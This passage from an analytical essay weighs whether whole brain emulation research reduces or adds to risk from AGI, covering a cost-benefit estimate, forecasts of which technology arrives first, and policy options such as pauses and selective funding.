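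The second row needs some explanation. Suppose the agreement has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, emulations take *T* months to build, and the money saves *D* months. The money matters only if the agreement collapses during the *D* months it saved. The chance of this is about

*h* × *D* × exp(−*hT*)

where exp(−*hT*) is the chance that the agreement lasts for *T* months. If it is very stable, emulations arrive in time without the extra money, and if it is very fragile, they arrive too late with it. The money helps most when *h* is 1/*T*. With *T* at 12 months and *D* at 0.3, that gives 0.9 per cent, which the author reduces to 0.3 because the real agreement is unlikely to have the ideal lifespan.

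The author expects the time saved to be small because an AGI would quickly redo most of the earlier research. Ten times as much money would save only 0.5 months, while a tenth as much would save 0.15 months, so small grants look much better per dollar. The author thinks $10 million might be worth spending, but not $1 billion.

All of these inputs are guesses. Raising both of the 10 per cent chances to 30 per cent would multiply the benefit by nine, to 27 in a million. The calculation also leaves out anything emulations might do after the first years of AGI.

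More importantly, the estimate leaves out the harm from faster AI, which the author considers negligible. But the benefit is tiny too. If every extra year before AGI lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days would raise it by about 22 in a million, or seven times the estimated benefit. The harm and benefit would be equal only if each extra year lowered the chance by about 0.14 percentage points. So the author's figures could support the critics' conclusion that the research does harm, though they imply that the harm is very small.

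### Which is likely to come first

In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons suggests the late 2040s for the first human emulation, assuming optimistic budgets and earlier success with a small animal. He adds that it could easily take another 20 to 50 years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that he seems to have in mind a frozen emulation of a generic human brain. A copy that learned and kept one person's character would presumably take longer.

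Forecasts for AGI vary as well. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their combined answers implied a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The survey is already old for such a fast-moving field.

| Forecast | Technology | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* | AGI | Probably 2031–2036, and by 2046 |
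| Grace and colleagues' survey | AI better than people at every task | 2047 (even odds) |
| Schons, for Asimov Press | Human emulation, possibly frozen | Late 2040s at the earliest, perhaps near 2100 |
| Sandberg's model, main version | Human emulation | 2064 (median) |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey | Human emulation | About 2125 (median) |

The forecast dates for AGI and emulation are close only if AGI takes as long as the older survey suggests and emulation goes as well as Schons hopes. On these forecasts, AGI is much more likely to come first, although none rules out a long delay in AGI.

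AGI could then bring emulation forward by decades. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* allows 3 to 12 months after AGI for working out the update rules, 2 to 4 months for testing on mice, and another 2 to 4 months for scanning and reconstructing a human brain. Several steps would stay slow however capable the AI was, because nerve cells have to mature and tissue has to soak in chemicals. The author thinks six months is just about possible, but more than a year is more likely. A human emulation might therefore still appear in the late 2030s, but AGI would have produced it, so it would not serve as protection against AGI.

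Only a long halt in AI development would probably reverse the order in which AI and emulation arrive. Such a halt would also deprive emulation researchers of the AI help they were counting on, unless its terms allowed them to keep using existing systems.

### The policies each position supports

The critics would stop projects that aim at human emulation but leave most ordinary neuroscience alone, because it is unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon. They would rely on treaties, professional norms and public disapproval, which they accept would not last forever but think could delay dangerous discoveries considerably. Byrnes doubts that governments could police researchers who try out ideas on small models and publish the results. Stopping would also have a drawback that the critics leave out. The hardware overhang would grow as chips kept improving, and Eckersley and Sandberg's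 case for early emulation would count against the delay.

A selective policy would judge each project by who could use its results. It would support maps of the hypothalamus and methods for checking whether an emulated worm matched a real one. A model of how the cortex learns would need much stronger justification, even if its authors meant to use it only for emulation. Funders would have to decide before the work began, because a laboratory that has found a powerful learning rule will be under great pressure to publish or sell it. They would also need advice from people with no stake in the project, because researchers tend to overrate how much their own work contributes to safety.

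Speeding up human emulation makes the most sense if governments have already stopped AGI research and expect to restart it. Some supporters would then fund emulation as the safer route to a powerful mind. Critics think this would undermine the ban, because emulation research would uncover methods for building AGI. Their one exception is a case where a company such as Flourish has already worked out how the brain learns but has not yet built a dangerous AI. Emulation researchers would then have few dangerous discoveries left to make, so a race to finish the project might be justified.

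Benjamin Hilton, in a 2022 profile for 80,000 Hours, favours research on how to govern emulation but is wary of speeding up the technology. He worries most that emulation work could lead to a kind of AI less trustworthy than people. Governance research could start with policies on publishing update rules and on who may inspect the computers. This research needs no brain scans and gives AI developers no information about how to build a mind, so even people who disagree about everything else in this debate could support it.
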